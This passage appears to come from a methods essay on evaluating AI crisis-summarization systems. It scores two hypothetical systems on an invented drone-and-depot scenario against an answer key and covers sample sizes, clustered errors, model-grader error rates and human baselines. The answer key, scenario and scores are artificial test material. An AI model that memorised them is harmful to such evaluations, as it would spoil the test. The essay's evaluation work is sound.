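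Swapping the two countries' names changes Swift's probabilities for why the airspace closed from 70% to 40% for hiding involvement, from 20% to 40% for fear of retaliation, and from 10% to 20% for safety. The motive shift is half the sum of the changes, (0.30 + 0.20 + 0.10) / 2 = 0.30. Wary gives each motive one third both times, so its motive shift is 0.

| Score | Swift | Wary | Sound account |
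|---|---|---|---|
| Copies added at 15:00 | 95% → 99% | 50% → 55% | 65% → 65% |
| Second witness added instead | 95% → 99% | 50% → 55% | 65% → 77.5% |
| Early closure | 4 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Cause stated once the evidence suffices | 3 of 3 | 1 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| Motive shift | 0.30 | 0 | 0 |
| Checkpoints the stale toll survives | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Facts given at the first chance | 4 of 6 | 0 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
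| Brier score for the drone | 0.39 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Average squared distance from the key | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0 |

A reader who followed the answer key exactly would get a Brier score of 0.17, no better than Wary's, because the early evidence pointed to a drone that wasn't there. On a single event, the Brier score reflects luck as well as judgment. Over many events the luck should average out, since claims that deserve 65% will turn out true about 65% of the time. Distance from the key isn't affected by luck, but it depends on who wrote the key. By that measure, both systems are well away from a sound account here.

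I would leave these rows separate. Combining them into one number, as the TREC tracks did, requires deciding how many hours of delay are as bad as one false headline, and a newspaper and an embassy would decide differently.

### How many events

Suppose the tester scores each event as a failure if the system stated a cause too early at any checkpoint. To have an 80% chance of telling a failure rate of $p_1$ from one of $p_2$, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, each system needs about

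$$n = (1.96 + 0.84)^2\,\frac{p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

events. For 10% and 20% this is 7.85 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 200. If each system gets its own events, the tester needs 400.

Giving both systems the same events cuts the number needed by more than half, because comparing the systems event by event removes the effect of some events being harder than others. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the formula, which subtracts twice the covariance of the two systems' scores from the variance. If the systems' failures have a correlation of 0.5 (a guess, to be replaced with a figure from a pilot), the variance falls from 0.25 to 0.13, and about 100 events are enough for both systems. Even with no correlation, the tester needs only one set of 200 events.

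Extra checkpoints don't substitute for extra events. A system that has decided on a drone at 15:00 will probably still believe in it at 16:00, so the second checkpoint adds little. By the effective-number formula used earlier for officials with related errors, eight checkpoints with a correlation of 0.6 are worth 8 / (1 + 7 × 0.6), or about 1.5 independent ones. Twenty-five events with eight checkpoints each look like 200 observations but are worth about 38. The remedy is a clustered standard error, which adds up the deviations from the average within each event before squaring them:

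$$SE_{\text{clustered}} = \frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{e}\Big(\sum_{t}(x_{e,t}-m)\Big)^2}$$

Here $x_{e,t}$ is the score at checkpoint $t$ of event $e$, $m$ is the average score and $n$ is the total number of checkpoints. On a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found that the clustered error was three times the ordinary one.

The altered versions of an event belong to the same cluster. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) has a similar problem with several paraphrases of one question, and it resamples whole questions, never single paraphrases. In Miller's example, running each question four times halves the variance, but no number of runs can remove more than two thirds of it, because the rest comes from which questions the tester chose.

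Comparing two systems on all nine rows of the score table also raises the chance of a false positive. If the rows were independent and the systems equally good, the chance of at least one "significant" difference would be 37%. The Python library *evalci* (2026) corrects for multiple comparisons and does the sample-size and clustering calculations.

### Who grades the accounts

A hundred events with eight checkpoints, six versions, three runs and two systems produce 28,800 accounts. People can't read them all, so a language model will have to do most of the grading, and people will have to check its grades.

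Model graders are fairly good at deciding whether an answer matches a known fact. When Suzgun and colleagues had three models mark free-form answers to news questions, all three agreed on 94.7% of them. When three models sorted the wrong answers by type of error, they all agreed only 54.5% of the time. It is therefore reasonable to ask a model whether an account gives a toll of four, but much less reasonable to ask it why the account went wrong. This is another reason to use the altered versions to identify the failure.

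Fact-matching by a model is also more reliable for ranking systems across many events than for judging them on a single crisis. Pradeep, Campos and colleagues (2025), in *The Great Nugget Recall*, automated TREC's nugget method and found strong agreement with NIST's assessors on how systems ranked overall, but weaker agreement topic by topic. In an early analysis of 21 topics, *Initial Nugget Evaluation Results for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (2024), the two overall rankings had a correlation of 0.783.

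Graders can wrongly fail careful accounts. In *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal questions, a model grader wrongly failed 10.8% of all answers and wrongly passed 0.9%. Some of the answers it wrongly failed were consistent with the facts but less specific than it required. A grader could likewise fail "at least four dead" when the answer key lists "four dead".

Such errors distort the result in a way the tester can calculate. Let TPR be the share of real failures that the grader catches and FPR the share of sound accounts that it wrongly fails. Then

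$$\text{measured failure rate} = \text{FPR} + (\text{TPR} - \text{FPR}) \times \text{true failure rate}$$

In the legal study, TPR works out to about 97% and FPR to 15%. A grader with those rates would report true failure rates of 10% and 20% as 23% and 31%. The gap shrinks from 10 points to 8 and the noise grows, so the test needs about 460 events per group instead of about 200. *Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) shows how to estimate the two rates from a small set of human labels and allow for the uncertainty in the estimates. The tester should estimate them separately for each system, because a grader that penalizes hedging would have a higher FPR for Wary than for Swift.

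Adding more graders helps less than one might expect. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), votes by copies of one Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94–0.97, so five votes gave barely more information than one. Even one of the strongest graders in that study changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of two answers was swapped, so the tester should randomize the order or grade each account alone. Grading sentence by sentence makes errors easier to find. On 492 sentences labelled by one person, the graders in *Averaging Bias* (2026) disagreed with the label about 10% to 29% of the time, depending on the model and the material.

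Human labels aren't always the right standard either. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge*, Narayanan (2026) compared one model's scores for 1,600 news summaries with those of two groups of people. The correlation was 0.43–0.61 with three experts and 0.03–0.07 with five crowdworkers, people hired online for small tasks. The crowdworkers weren't guessing, since each one's scores had a correlation of about 0.62 with the others' average. But their ratings depended on the article and hardly at all on which system had summarized it, so they couldn't have told a good summarizer from a bad one. Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right, and they had seen one another's first scores before settling on their own. For the depot, two people with newsroom or intelligence experience should write the key separately, and the tester should publish how often they disagreed about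 when there was enough evidence.

### Comparing the systems with people

A failure rate of 15% is hard to interpret until we know how often people fail on the same events. There are four practical comparisons, and each is useful for a different question.

A newspaper's live blog is a useful comparison because the public would otherwise have read it and its entries are timestamped. But its writers can phone the fire chief, so a system may do worse than the blog because it lacks their sources, not because its judgment is worse. The tester must also keep the blog out of the reports given to the system, or the system can copy it. News agency summaries are useful for measuring delay, since editors often hold back a claim until they can confirm it. Official reports are another option. *CrisisFACTS* (McCreadie and Buntain, 2023) used real American incident reports, which response teams write for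 officials and the next shift, as a standard for summaries. Those teams also know things that never reach the web.

Comparing a summary's wording with a human text is a poor way to score it. Buntain and colleagues compared Wikipedia's summaries of disasters with summaries assembled from the facts that NIST's assessors had marked as useful. They overlapped by only 0.039 on ROUGE-2, which measures shared two-word phrases on a scale from 0 to 1. The tester should score the human texts claim by claim, as with the systems' summaries.

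The fairest comparison gives human analysts the same frozen reports, checkpoints and standing questions as the system, with a time limit. At twenty minutes per checkpoint, with one analyst per event and a hundred events, this takes about 267 hours. Nobody can see the same event afresh twice, so each altered version needs a different analyst, and the tester has to assign analysts at random because they differ. A practical compromise is to give people thirty randomly chosen events and accept that only large differences will show.

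### What a good result would leave open

Suppose a system finishes 200 events with no early closures. Its true failure rate could still be as high as 1.5%, the usual 95% limit. The limit for any one kind of event is much higher. If ten of the 200 involved deliberate deception, the failure rate on that kind of event could still be as high as 26%.

Deception is also hard to sample, because people who plant stories adapt to what works. The subtle falsehoods that misled the systems in the BBC news test came from researchers, not from a government aiming them at a particular crisis. A tester can add forged reports to the archive, but a pass shows only that the system resists those forgeries.

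The choice of events limits the result in the same way. Suzgun and colleagues chose the BBC partly because search engines index it well, and they expect worse results for less prominent outlets. Even with BBC news, every system did worst in Hindi. A tester who used a hundred explosions covered in English by international agencies would learn very little about how a system summarizes a fire in a town whose only reporter writes in Hausa. To test that, they would have to record the town's news while the event is happening.
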